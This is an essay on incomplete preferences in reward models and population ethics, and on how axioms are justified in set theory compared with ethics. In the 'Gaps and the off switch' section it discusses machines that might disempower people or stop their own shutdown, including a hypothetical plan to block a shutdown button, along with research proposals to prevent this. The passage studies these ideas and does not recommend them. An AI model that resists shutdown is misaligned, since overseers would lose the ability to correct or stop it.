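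This difficulty can arise within one person's judgments, whereas the one in Arrow's theorem comes from disagreement between people. A single thoughtful supervisor might choose A+ over A, B over A+, B′ over B, and A over B′. These choices form a cycle, which a reward model cannot produce, so training has to override at least one of them.

Which conviction the reward model overrides can depend on details that nobody considered. Suppose supervisors judge each of the four pairs equally often. Ninety per cent of them choose A+ over A, B over A+ and B′ over B, and 60 per cent choose A over B′. The best Bradley-Terry fit scores each of the first three winners about 0.32 above the loser, so B′ scores about 0.95 above A. The model's ranking therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which most of the supervisors rejected. If 90 per cent had rejected it, all four populations would get the same score,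 and the model would rate a thousand excellent lives and a vast number of lives barely worth living as equally good.

Collecting more judgements of the same kind would only make these scores more precise. Eckersley prefers a ranking that has gaps or expresses uncertainty. A developer who insists on a complete ranking should at least ask supervisors to compare A with B′ directly. If supervisors see only the small steps, each of which looks like an improvement, the machine will learn to prefer B′ to A even though nobody was asked to compare them.

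## Should a machine's ranking of outcomes have gaps?

A reward model gives every population a number, so it has to rank A above B′, B′ above A, or the two equally. Completeness, the first of the expected utility axioms, requires any ranking to do the same for every pair of options. A ranking that violates completeness has gaps, which are pairs of options that are neither ranked nor tied. People can reject completeness, as they can any axiom. The economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) takes up this doubt.

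### Law or music

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. To find out whether they are equally good, we can make one of them slightly better and see what happens:

1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the music career.
2. The same law career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original law career.
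3. The better-paid law career is still not better than the music career.
4. If law and music were equally good, anything better than the law career would also be better than the music career. By step 2, that would include the better-paid law career, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good, and there is a gap.

The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. One objection is that people don't know which career is better. A small raise would leave them about as unsure as before, so we should expect them to be reluctant to call the better-paid law career better, whether the ranking has a gap or one career is better and they can't find out which.

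John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness. "Better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and counting hairs does not settle whether a borderline man is bald. On this view, law is better than music, worse, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for gaps. Suppose we improve the law career step by step until it is clearly better than music, and pass through a gap on the way. If the gap has a blurred upper edge, some law career on that edge is definitely not worse than music, while it is neither true nor false that it is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that such a career is better, so it cannot be on a blurred edge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports many counterexamples to the principle, and Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* offers a model of value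 that allows both vagueness and gaps.

Chang accepts the argument but denies that the options are incomparable. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, gets slightly worse at each step, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". The argument resembles the old puzzle about taking grains from a heap one at a time, and critics have objected to it for that reason.

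On all three views, a machine should not record law and music as equally good, because the next small raise would then decide between them. But people who label training data usually have no way to report a gap. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone forced to choose between incomparable answers may choose differently next time, and so will look irrational to the machine. In their model, a machine always leaves the final decision to a fully rational person, but it leaves the decision to a person who seems to make mistakes only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what that person wants.

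Forced choices also distort the scores, because the fitted model can show a preference where the ranking has a gap. Suppose everyone prefers a better-paid law career to the original one, but choices between music and either law career split evenly. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit scores music about 0.76 below the better-paid law career and 0.76 above the original. It therefore predicts that 68 per cent will choose the better-paid law career over music, and that 68 per cent will choose music over the original, when only half do in each case.

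### Why one undecided link is not enough

Eckersley recommends that machines making high-stakes decisions have uncertain objectives, such as a ranking of outcomes with gaps. Eckersley thinks supervisors who decline to choose between two outcomes may be torn between aims they cannot trade off against each other. Designers usually assume instead that these supervisors don't know which outcome is better or find the two about equal.

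In the simplest of Arrhenius's theorems, the conditions imply that A+ is at least as good as A, B is at least as good as A+, B′ is better than B, and A is at least as good as B′. We cannot leave only the most doubtful of these four comparisons undecided, because the other three settle it. For example, if we leave out the comparison between A and B′, the other three still imply, by transitivity, that B′ is better than A.

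The same happens in a cycle of any length. If we leave one link undecided, the remaining links still form a chain between its two ends, and transitivity settles how those ends compare. Eckersley concludes that at least two links must be undecided. Two are enough for a single cycle. If we leave both A versus B′ and A+ versus B undecided, we still hold that A+ is at least as good as A and that B′ is better than B, but no chain connects those two pairs.

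This limits a proposal of Parfit's. He wanted to keep the judgement that A is better than a vast crowd with poor lives, and to say that B and A+ are only "imprecisely" equal, which amounts to a gap. But this leaves only one comparison undecided in the cycle of four populations, and the other three imply that A+ is better than B, which rules out the gap. Parfit's proposal can work only if the descent from A to the crowd goes through many smaller steps, at least two of which contain gaps.

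Arrhenius doubts that there are gaps at such steps. Parfit traced them to a conflict between the quality of the best things in life and the quantity of welfare. But the best-off can lose slightly at each step while the worst-off gain at least as much, and their gain may include more of the best things, so it is hard to see which values conflict. The gaps also have to remain no matter how many people gain. Chang admits that a gap normally closes when one option improves enough, as when a large enough raise makes a career in law better than one in music, but thinks this case may be an exception.

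A ranking with gaps also fails to satisfy the original conditions. Inequality Aversion requires B to be at least as good as A+, and B isn't if there is a real gap between them. Eckersley calls such a condition "uncertainly satisfied", but it would be more accurate to say that the planner has replaced it with a weaker one, which requires only that B not be worse than A+. The planner escapes the theorem by weakening two convictions instead of abandoning one. I think that is reasonable, given how hard it is to choose which one to abandon.

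### Probabilities over rankings

Eckersley's other version keeps complete rankings but leaves the machine uncertain which one is right. The machine might assign a 70 per cent probability to A being better than B, and 30 per cent to the reverse.

An impossibility theorem that rests on a cycle of *n* links limits how confident one can be in those links. Every complete, transitive ranking breaks at least one link, so the probabilities of breaking each link must add up to at least 1. At least one link therefore has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken. Eckersley derives the same bound less directly, from the limits that transitivity sets on confidence about the two ends of a chain.

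With four links, at least one must have a probability of 25 per cent or more of being broken. A machine can reach this bound by giving equal probability to four rankings that each break a different link. If the machine is certain that B′ is better than B, as nearly everyone is, at least one of the other three links must have a probability of a third or more of being broken.

The bound is weak for long cycles. With 20 links, a machine can be 95 per cent sure of each. One decision rule Eckersley suggests is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise to ask a human. A machine that follows this rule and receives one offer at a time could accept all 20 swaps without asking anyone and end up with the population it started with. It would ask if it compared all 20 populations at once, because each would have only a 5 per cent chance of being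 best.

Doubt about the right ranking also calls for a different response from the machine than a gap does. If there is a right answer, research may find it or a supervisor may know it, but a real gap leaves nothing to find, so a supervisor can only provide a decision. Doubt also need not leave the machine with an incomplete ranking, as a gap does. If each candidate ranking came with scores on a common scale, the machine could average the scores, weighted by probability, and get a complete ranking. The impossibility theorems would then apply to that ranking in full.

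Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* argues that the standard case for transitivity depends on whether preferences like those about law and music are incomplete or merely indeterminate.

### Adding up without a single set of weights

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each person and the collective have complete rankings. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) drops that assumption and keeps the other expected utility axioms, with continuity slightly strengthened. A person whose ranking has gaps then has a set of utility functions instead of one. That person finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

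Danan and colleagues assume a Pareto principle: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the collective. Under a technical condition, every utility function *V* in the collective's set then has the form

*V* = *c* + *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where each *u*ᵢ comes from person *i*'s set and no weight is negative. When each set is built from finitely many functions, one can prove this by treating every one of those functions as a separate person with a complete ranking. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the enlarged group. With only Pareto indifference, the collective may add one of a person's functions and subtract another.

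Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, and a machine whose ranking can have gaps may use a range of weights instead of choosing one. Suppose Ann and Bob have complete preferences, and the machine uses every weight for Ann from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to Bob. One plan gives Ann 10 and Bob nothing, and another gives Bob 8 and Ann nothing. The plans score 4 and 4.8 when Ann's weight is 0.4, but 6 and 3.2 when it is 0.6, so the machine leaves them unranked. If the second plan gives Bob only 5, it scores 3 and 2 at those weights, and the first plan wins across the whole range. Somebody still has to choose the range, and if it includes every possible weight, the machine can rank two plans only when Ann and Bob agree.

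The collective ranking can also have fewer gaps than the individual rankings. Suppose Ann and Bob each have one utility function that favours a holiday by the sea and one that favours a holiday in the mountains, so neither of them ranks one holiday above the other. A machine can satisfy Danan and colleagues' conditions by keeping only the function that favours the sea, and so rank the sea higher.

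Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a principle that rules this out. If nobody finds one lottery at least as good as another, the collective must not do so either. So if everyone is undecided between two lotteries, the collective must be undecided too. If Ann prefers the sea and Bob reserves judgement, the machine may prefer the sea or stay undecided, but it may not rank the mountains at least as high as the sea.

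Kurata and Nakamura assume that everyone's utility functions agree about at least one pair of outcomes. They prove that the new principle then requires the collective's set to contain, for every choice of one function from each person's set, some weighted sum of the chosen functions. This limits what the collective may leave out, whereas Danan and colleagues' result limits what it may include. If everyone has the same set and both principles hold, the collective must have that set too. The new principle leaves a machine undecided more often, but if the machine is supposed to defer to people, settling questions that all of them leave open seems worse.

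*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem that requires neither completeness nor continuity and allows infinitely many people.

Gaps help less when the collective ranking is based only on people's rankings. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) shows that if rankings may have gaps, Arrow's conditions no longer force a dictatorship but still force an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, the collective ranking places one option at least as high as another exactly when every member of some fixed group does. The group can include everybody, which is fair, but then a single objector can block a ranking. For the three annotators whose majority preferences form a cycle, including everybody leaves all three pairs of answers unranked.

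### What to do at a gap

A machine that does nothing when it cannot rank the options has still made a choice. For example, if a health service's system cannot decide who should get a laboratory test, the laboratory stands idle. Eckersley lists some alternatives, such as asking a human, choosing at random or searching for an option that is clearly better, but considers none ideal.

The economist Amartya Sen answers that one may choose any option that is not worse than any other available option. This rule permits either career, but it also permits a bad sequence of choices. Someone with the law career may swap it for music, since music is not worse. Later, that person may swap music for a law career with a slightly lower salary, since that is not worse than music. The person then has a worse law career than the one they started with.

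Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* and uses it to defend completeness. The agent might never face such a sequence of offers, but Gustafsson holds that rationality should not depend on luck. Defenders of gaps answer that the preferences permit the loss but don't force it, so a better choice rule can forbid it.

A simple rule is to swap only for something better. This prevents the loss but can miss a gain. Suppose the lawyer could swap law for music today and music for the better-paid law career tomorrow. The rule forbids the first swap, so the lawyer keeps the original career and misses the better-paid one.

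Under Elliott Thornley's rule, an agent never chooses an option worse than one it previously turned down. The lawyer who gave up law for music must therefore refuse the worse-paid law career. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) applies the idea to whole plans. At each point the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and avoids any that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up with something worse than another plan would have given it, and extends the result to choices under uncertainty.

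In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley found that none of the theorems people cite supports the common claim that advanced machines must end up maximising expected utility because otherwise others could exploit them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes completeness, which means that the ranking has no gaps. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists require only that one could fill the gaps in a person's preferences without creating an inconsistency.

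These rules require memory. A service that handles each request without any record of earlier ones could move a patient from one treatment to a second, incomparable one on Monday, and then to a worse version of the first on Tuesday. To avoid this, the service and every copy of it that deals with the same patient would need a record of the options already turned down.

### Gaps and risk

Rules that take the past into account do not settle how to compare gambles. In an example from Caspar Hare, the results of two options depend on a coin toss. The first option gives a slightly improved law career on heads and a slightly improved music career on tails. The second gives the ordinary music career on heads and the ordinary law career on tails. The first option guarantees an improved career, which seems a good reason to take it. Yet whichever way the coin lands, that career is not better than the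 one the second option would have given. Hare would take the first option, though other philosophers disagree. Danan and colleagues' agents would also take it, since all their utility functions give it a higher average.

In a harder case, a hospital's system scores three treatments for length of life and comfort. Treatment A scores (4, 0), B scores (0, 4) and C scores (1.9, 1.9). The system ranks one option above another if and only if its average is higher on both counts. A coin toss between A and B averages (2, 2), so the system prefers the toss to C, even though the toss can only result in A or B and the system ranks neither of them above C.

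*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes the axiom that one lottery can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The paper proves that when a ranking has gaps over a rich enough range of options, this axiom conflicts with the Independence axiom of expected utility. Anyone who accepts such gaps must therefore give up one of these two plausible axioms.

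### Gaps and the off switch

Eckersley also hoped that uncertain objectives would make powerful machines less dangerous. He conjectured that a machine certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that an uncertain one will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He supported this mainly by an analogy with totalitarian politics. The exception may cover the most important case, in which people could switch the machine off. Being switched off would frustrate almost any objective, so preventing it could be better under every ranking the machine considers.

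A gap helps only if it falls between the right outcomes. Thornley has proposed building machines with gaps between outcomes that differ in when someone shuts the machine down. If the machine were merely indifferent between these outcomes, any small advantage of a later shutdown would make it prefer that one. A gap remains even when one outcome is slightly improved, as the example of law and music showed, so the machine has no reason to go to any trouble to delay the shutdown.

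In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objected that a machine using Petersen's rule would choose a plan at the start and then behave as if its preferences were complete. The plan might include preventing anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Petersen replied that choosing an option does not reveal a preference for it. A machine offered careers in law, better-paid law and music might choose music today and better-paid law tomorrow. Petersen agreed that gaps alone do not make a machine safe to switch off, and said that Thornley's proposal adds requirements for that reason. Wentworth's point still matters for a machine that plans once and then runs for years, because its operators are left with the plan it chose, even if it might have chosen another.

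Benavoli and colleagues instead give absolute priority to an instruction to shut down, ahead of the machine's other tasks, which violates continuity.

### Is a gap like an undecided statement?

On Raz's view, a gap in a ranking only slightly resembles incompleteness in a logical theory, because a moral theory that proves there is a gap between law and music leaves nothing undecided about how they compare.

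Broome's view is closer than Raz's to the independence of the continuum hypothesis from ZFC. If "better" is vague, it can be made precise in several ways, and law is better than music on some of them but not on others. Similarly, if ZFC is consistent, the continuum hypothesis is true in some of its models and false in others. Broome can also say that law is either better than music, worse or equally good, even though none of the three is definitely true, just as ZFC proves that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false without proving which. Raz has to deny that law is better, worse or equally good.

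A ranking with gaps is similar in structure to a set of axioms, even when the gaps don't come from vagueness. One can describe such a ranking by listing all the complete rankings that extend it. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every ranking on the list places the first at least as high as the second, just as a statement follows from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in all their models.

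One can always fill the gaps in a transitive ranking, but in population ethics the completed ranking will violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions outright. Gödel's theorems are about what one can prove from a list of axioms, so they give no reason to expect gaps in a ranking of careers or populations.

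## How are axioms justified in mathematics, and can ethics do the same?

People who doubt completeness usually do so because of a case like the choice between law and music, so they are judging the axiom by what follows from it. Mathematics has a mostly undeserved reputation for working in the opposite direction, starting from axioms no one can doubt and deriving theorems that are just as certain. Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, went through the axioms of ZFC one by one and found that choosing them was never just a matter of writing down the obvious. Few axioms in ethics are beyond doubt, so ethics could hardly copy a method that required such axioms.

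A principle can seem obvious and still be false. It seems obvious, for example, that every property determines a set, namely the set of all things that have the property. At the start of the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell found a counterexample, the property of being a set that is not a member of itself. If the set of all such sets is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. This is a contradiction, so no such set exists.

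### Two axioms that needed defending

Set theorists give two kinds of reason for an axiom. Intrinsic support comes from the idea of a set. On the usual picture, sets form in stages, and each stage collects things that appeared earlier. If *a* and *b* have both appeared by some stage, the set containing only those two appears at the next, so the axiom that any two things form a pair has intrinsic support. Extrinsic support comes from an axiom's results, such as the theorems it makes provable and how well it organizes what mathematicians already accept.

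The axiom of infinity states that there is an infinite set. Calculus needs it because finite sets are not enough to define the real numbers, whereas arithmetic can use each whole number as needed without collecting them all. This need is an extrinsic reason to accept the axiom. Many set theorists now treat an infinite stage as part of the conception of sets, which would make the support intrinsic. But Maddy doubts that they would have adopted this view if Georg Cantor had not first taken the risk of assuming infinite sets and shown how much one could do with them. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, argue that the line between the two kinds of support is neither clear nor precise, and the history of this axiom supports their claim. Mărăşoiu (2018), in *Why believe infinite sets exist?*, goes further, arguing that the axiom has neither kind of support.

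The Axiom of Choice met more resistance. According to the axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets that do not overlap, there is a set with exactly one member from each. Russell illustrated this with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. The rule "take the left one" selects a shoe from every pair, but there is no such rule for socks, and the axiom asserts that a selection exists anyway. Ernst Zermelo used it in 1904 to prove that every set can be well-ordered, meaning ordered so that every non-empty part has a first member. The proof drew strong objections, and Zermelo drew up the first list of axioms for set theory in 1908 largely to defend it.

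Zermelo gave both kinds of reason for accepting the axiom of choice. He argued that mathematicians had long used it without noticing, and would not have done so unless it was self-evident. Three of its severest critics, Baire, Borel and Lebesgue, turned out to have relied on it themselves. He also listed seven theorems that he thought nobody could prove without it. One is that countably many countable sets together form a countable set. A set is countable if its members can be listed, even in an endless list.

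The extrinsic reasons seem to have done more to persuade people. Bartel van der Waerden used the Axiom of Choice throughout an influential algebra textbook in 1930. Dutch colleagues persuaded him to remove it from the second edition in 1937, but other algebraists protested so strongly about what was lost that he restored it in the third.

### From theorems back to axioms

In *The Philosophical Importance of Mathematical Logic*, Russell explained why supporting an axiom by its theorems is not circular, even though the theorems are deduced from the axiom. We need not come to know things in the order we deduce them. For example, nobody believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because of an axiom about sets. We may be certain of the consequences while the premises are only probable, and the premises may owe that probability to their true consequences.

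Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, trace this idea from Russell to Kurt Gödel, who compared axioms to laws of nature. Physicists accept a law because it accounts for what they observe, and set theorists can accept an axiom because it accounts for what they find evident. Gödel also believed that axioms can have intrinsic support, and wrote that the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true".

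Maddy found that set theorists also rely on rules of thumb too vague to be axioms. One is to maximise, so that there are as many sets as possible. Another is to stay "one step back from disaster" by weakening a natural principle just enough to avoid contradiction. Maddy later held that only mathematical considerations should decide which axioms to adopt. *Maddy and Mathematics* argues that this position fails to achieve what it should, and that there is a tension in how it uses the language of justification and evidence. Maddy's position would be hard to transfer to ethics in any case, because people who disagree about ethical axioms often disagree about what ethics is for.

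### The search for an axiom to settle the continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis is the hardest test of these methods, because settling it requires a new axiom and a reason to believe that axiom.

In 1938 Gödel had a candidate for a new axiom, the axiom of constructibility, which says that every set can be defined, stage by stage, from earlier ones. It implies the continuum hypothesis. By 1944 he had turned against the axiom because it allows as few sets as possible, while the idea of a set seemed to him to call for as many as possible. He later argued that the continuum hypothesis is false because it has "highly implausible consequences", such as sets of real numbers that have as many members as the set of all reals but are extremely thin in another respect. The set theorist Tony Martin replied that it was hard to see why some of these consequences were implausible.

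In 1986, Chris Freiling argued against the continuum hypothesis by imagining two darts thrown at the number line. If the hypothesis is true, the real numbers can be put in an order where each has only countably many before it. Countable sets are so sparse that the second dart has probability zero of hitting a number that comes before the first dart's number in this order. The throws are alike, so the first dart also has probability zero of hitting a number that comes before the second's. But of any two different numbers, one must come first, so Freiling concluded that no such order exists. Critics answer that similar reasoning about larger sets would show that the reals cannot be well-ordered, which contradicts the axiom of choice. Freiling disputes that extending the argument this way is natural.

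Gödel hoped that large cardinal axioms would decide the continuum hypothesis. These axioms assert that there are infinite sets far bigger than any ZFC can prove to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have settled many of the questions ZFC leaves open, but Azriel Levy, Robert Solovay and others showed that the standard ones cannot settle the continuum hypothesis.

Koellner, in *Truth in Mathematics*, uses a neighbouring success to show how strong extrinsic support can be. Imagine a game in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and a rule fixed in advance decides which endless sequences count as a win for the first player. An axiom of determinacy states that one player has a winning strategy whenever the rule is definable in a certain precise sense. Koellner lists several kinds of evidence for it:

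- It has consequences about sets of real numbers that look right on their own.
- Hugh Woodin proved that those consequences together imply the axiom. In physics, a rival theory might always fit the same observations.
- Large cardinal axioms, which seem to have nothing to do with games, also imply it.
- So do some strong theories that contradict one another.

Koellner concludes that accepting the axiom is more than a matter of convenience. He does not claim that there is a similar case for or against the continuum hypothesis, but he denies that its independence from ZFC shows it has no answer. He and Woodin have described discoveries that would favour the view that it has no answer, but Koellner sees growing evidence that mathematicians will not make them.

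Woodin's own results give reasons both for and against the continuum hypothesis. Cohen's method, called forcing, is the main way to show that ZFC leaves a question open, so Woodin looked for axioms that would prevent forcing from doing this for whole classes of questions. Given suitable large cardinals, the continuum hypothesis is such an axiom for one class, and no essentially different statement of the same complexity is. If an unproved conjecture holds, there is also such an axiom for another class, and every axiom that works for that class makes the continuum hypothesis false. Woodin at first used results of the second kind to argue against the hypothesis, but later turned to a proposed axiom, "V = Ultimate L", that would make it true.

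Hamkins argues in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* that the continuum hypothesis is already settled. In his view, there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and mathematicians' detailed knowledge of how the hypothesis behaves across these universes is the answer.

### The same steps in ethics

Ash and Clarke-Doane identify Russell's method with reflective equilibrium, the method that John Rawls made famous in ethics. One adjusts general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. The Axiom of Choice and the total view of populations can go through it side by side:

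| Step | Set theory | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Start with judgements that seem right | Countably many countable sets form a countable set | It is better if everyone's life goes better |
| Find a principle that accounts for them | The Axiom of Choice | The total view |
| Derive something unwelcome | One can take a ball apart and build two of the same size | The Repugnant Conclusion |
| Give way somewhere | Accept the result, or allow choices only from countable collections | Accept the result, or apply the principle only to populations of equal size |

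Proof does the same work in both columns. It establishes what a principle implies, and leaves open whether to keep the principle.

James Rachels contrasted ethics with mathematics because mathematics has proofs. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, replies in part that a mathematical proof shows only that a theorem is true if the axioms are. Anyone can choose some moral axioms and prove moral theorems in the same sense, as Arrhenius does in population ethics.

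Rachels could answer that the axioms of mathematics are self-evident and moral ones are not. Clarke-Doane's counterexample is the axiom of replacement. Under this axiom, replacing each member of a set according to a definite rule produces a set. This sounds harmless, but it implies that extremely large sets exist, including one that the logician George Boolos thought probably does not exist. People accept replacement because it also implies more modest claims that they already believe.

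Another philosopher, Brian Leiter, holds that people disagree more persistently about the foundations of moral theory than about those of mathematics. Clarke-Doane points out that mathematicians have disputed foundations at every level. Hermann Weyl rejected a basic principle of calculus, and Edward Nelson rejected the general principle of mathematical induction, which lets one prove something about all whole numbers by showing that it holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Few mathematicians join these disputes, but few have a considered view on which axioms are true, and Clarke-Doane thinks the proportion of those with a view who disagree matters more than the raw number. Disputes about induction are also harder to blame on religion or self-interest than many moral disputes are.

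The argument from proportions is weakened by a selection effect. Mathematicians who are content with induction have little reason to write about it, so doubters are likely to be overrepresented among people with published views. Clarke-Doane is more convincing about the simplest claims, since hardly anyone disputes that 7 is prime or that burning babies for fun is wrong. But agreement on such claims does little to establish a theory, since Nelson could accept that 7 is prime and still reject induction.

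### Do people agree on the data?

If axioms are like laws of nature, something has to serve as the observations. Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that the comparison with science fails here. Physicists who believe in dark matter and those who would rather change the law of gravity largely agree on the telescope observations. At a workshop on quantum mechanics, 13 experts voted for one interpretation, 8 for another and 9 for various others, while 18 chose none or were undecided. But they all accepted the same experimental results.

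In set theory, people disagree about the data as well. The axiom of foundation rules out sets that contain themselves. Some set theorists find such sets pathological, and others find it arbitrary to ban them. A mathematician who rejects an axiom does not usually think that other people can see something he or she cannot, as a colour-blind scientist does about colours. Ash and Clarke-Doane add that intuitions often seem to depend on where someone studied and with whom.

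Ethics looks much the same. Egalitarians think that an equal split between Ann and Bob is better than a coin toss between them, and utilitarians do not. They disagree about the verdict itself, not just about how to explain it. Hare and Tännsjö accept the Repugnant Conclusion, while other philosophers take its falsehood as a given that any theory has to respect. Ash and Clarke-Doane draw the radical conclusion that rival axioms in both fields can each be true of their own subject matter.

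But mathematicians share more data than this suggests. Koellner counts verified calculations as the counterpart of single observations, such as the finding that a particular string of symbols is not a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. A string that was such a proof would count against the axioms for everybody, whatever their intuitions. Woodin was so confident in one group of strong axioms that he announced in 2006 that he would resign his post if anyone proved them inconsistent, and ask for it to be given to that person. Moral axioms can be tested for consistency too, and Arrhenius's conditions are inconsistent when combined with transitivity. But passing this test shows only that a list of axioms is consistent, and many incompatible lists can pass.

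### What mathematics has and ethics lacks

Franklin (2021), in *'Let no-one ignorant of geometry…'*, objects that Clarke-Doane compares ethics with the wrong part of mathematics. Most of mathematics does not rest on the disputed axioms. For example, doubts about infinite sets do not affect Leonhard Euler's eighteenth-century proof that no single walk could cross all seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. A walk that passes through a piece of land uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four pieces of land had an odd number.

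Even when mathematicians use a disputed axiom to prove a theorem, the theorem often doesn't depend on it. Gödel's work implies that anything ZFC proves about the whole numbers alone can also be proved without Choice. The Riemann hypothesis can be restated as a claim about whole numbers, so although its Lean proof uses an axiom of choice, someone who rejects Choice has no reason on that account to doubt the theorem. Disagreement about ethical axioms much more easily leads to disagreement about particular cases. For example, someone who moves from the total view to the average view must change their verdict on a great many pairs of populations.

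Franklin thinks that ethics also has a secure core, with the equal worth of persons at its centre. But he notes that Plato and Aristotle hardly recognised equal worth, that slave-owning societies rejected it, and that Peter Singer replaces it with equal consideration of interests. From this, Singer concludes that killing a healthy newborn can be permissible. For Franklin, this shows how much depends on which kind of equality one starts from. The disagreement also shows that little of the core is uncontested, compared with arithmetic.

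Mathematics also gets support from its use in science. Gilbert Harman argued that physicists need mathematical principles to explain what they observe, but never seem to need moral ones. If observations are evidence for whatever best explains them, they indirectly support mathematics but not ethics. Clarke-Doane replies that this argument is contested even for mathematics. Hartry Field has tried to show that physics could do without numbers, since numbers do not cause anything to move. The support from science also stops well short of the disputed axioms. W. V. Quine, who helped to develop the argument, regarded the larger infinities of set theory as "mathematical recreation" because science does not use them. Harman's argument therefore distinguishes ethics from calculus more than from the set theory that science does not use.

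### Two balls and a repugnant conclusion

Philosophers often abandon an ethical axiom because they dislike a consequence. Sider, for example, declined to endorse his own formula for ranking populations. Most mathematicians, by contrast, kept the axiom of choice despite its unwelcome consequences. The most famous is a theorem that Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved in 1924, which says that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and, just by moving and turning them, reassemble them into two solid balls, each the same size as the original.

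Mathematicians could accept the axiom of Choice, even though it implies that a ball can be cut into pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size, because they knew where the intuition against this went wrong. Moving a piece does not change its volume, so if every piece had a volume, the total would stay the same and one ball could not become two. Some of the pieces must therefore have no volume, not even zero. They are sets of points too irregular to measure, and Choice implies that they exist without giving any way to describe them. The intuition that rearranging things cannot create volume still holds when every piece has a volume. Koellner's determinacy axiom also implies that a ball cannot be doubled using definable pieces.

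A defender of the total view would need a similar explanation for the Repugnant Conclusion. Perhaps people hear "barely worth living" and picture misery, although by definition these lives are good for the people who live them. This is a better suggestion than that people cannot grasp very large numbers, because many people would still prefer 1,000 excellent lives to a million that are barely worth living, and a million is only the population of a large city. Picturing misery resembles the mistake of assuming that every piece of the ball has a volume, but nobody can prove that it is responsible for people's reaction. A person can keep the definition in mind and still find the conclusion repugnant, whereas someone who learns that the pieces have no volume no longer has an argument against the two balls.

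Given the rest of ZFC, the axiom of Choice is equivalent to the claim that of any two sets, one is at least as large as the other. Anyone who denies Choice to avoid the Banach–Tarski paradox must therefore accept that some sets can't be compared in size. Similarly, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion in population ethics means giving up another claim that seemed plausible. But algebraists without Choice lost theorems they were using every day, while a philosopher who gives up the total view for populations of different sizes can keep it for populations of the same size, where most of its support came from.

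Mathematicians can also put off deciding whether to accept a disputed axiom. Zermelo suggested marking the theorems that need the Axiom of Choice, so that anyone with doubts could treat the rest as a separate branch, and mathematicians still often note where they use it. A government choosing between two housing policies cannot set the disputed cases aside, because it will adopt one or the other.

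## Could people agree on a set of ethical axioms?

Governments and developers of AI systems could defend their decisions more easily if the people affected accepted the axioms behind them. Agreement doesn't prove an axiom true, since everybody might be wrong, but Henry Sidgwick thought that disagreement could be enough to make an axiom uncertain.

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, gave four conditions that a seemingly self-evident statement must meet to be as certain as anything can be:

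- Its terms are clear and precise.
- It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
- It is consistent with everything else one accepts as self-evident.
- Nobody whose judgement is as good as one's own denies it.

People need to reflect carefully because they easily mistake a habit or a wish for an insight. Sidgwick gives the example of etiquette, where people often see at a glance what is polite, as clearly as they see what is right, although only custom makes it polite. The condition about other people is needed because when two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. If one of them has no more reason to suspect the other's judgment than their own, they can't be confident about who is wrong.

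Sidgwick concluded that the rules of ordinary morality fail these tests. Nearly everyone accepts them while they are vague, but people disagree about them once they are precise enough to apply. For instance, most people agree that one should keep promises, but not on whether this includes a promise obtained by a lie. As *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions* summarises the argument, the rules are either unclear or, once clear, disputed or in conflict with one another. Sidgwick had more hope for abstract principles, such as that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view. Yet he found it just as evident that people have reason to put their own good first, and he never reconciled the two.

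The axioms of decision theory and population ethics are already precise, so they pass the test of clarity, but many fail one of the other tests. Arrhenius's conditions on populations are inconsistent when combined with transitivity. Careful critics have disputed Completeness and the Independence axiom of expected utility for decades. Anonymity does better, and so does the principle that an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it, at least when no risk is involved.

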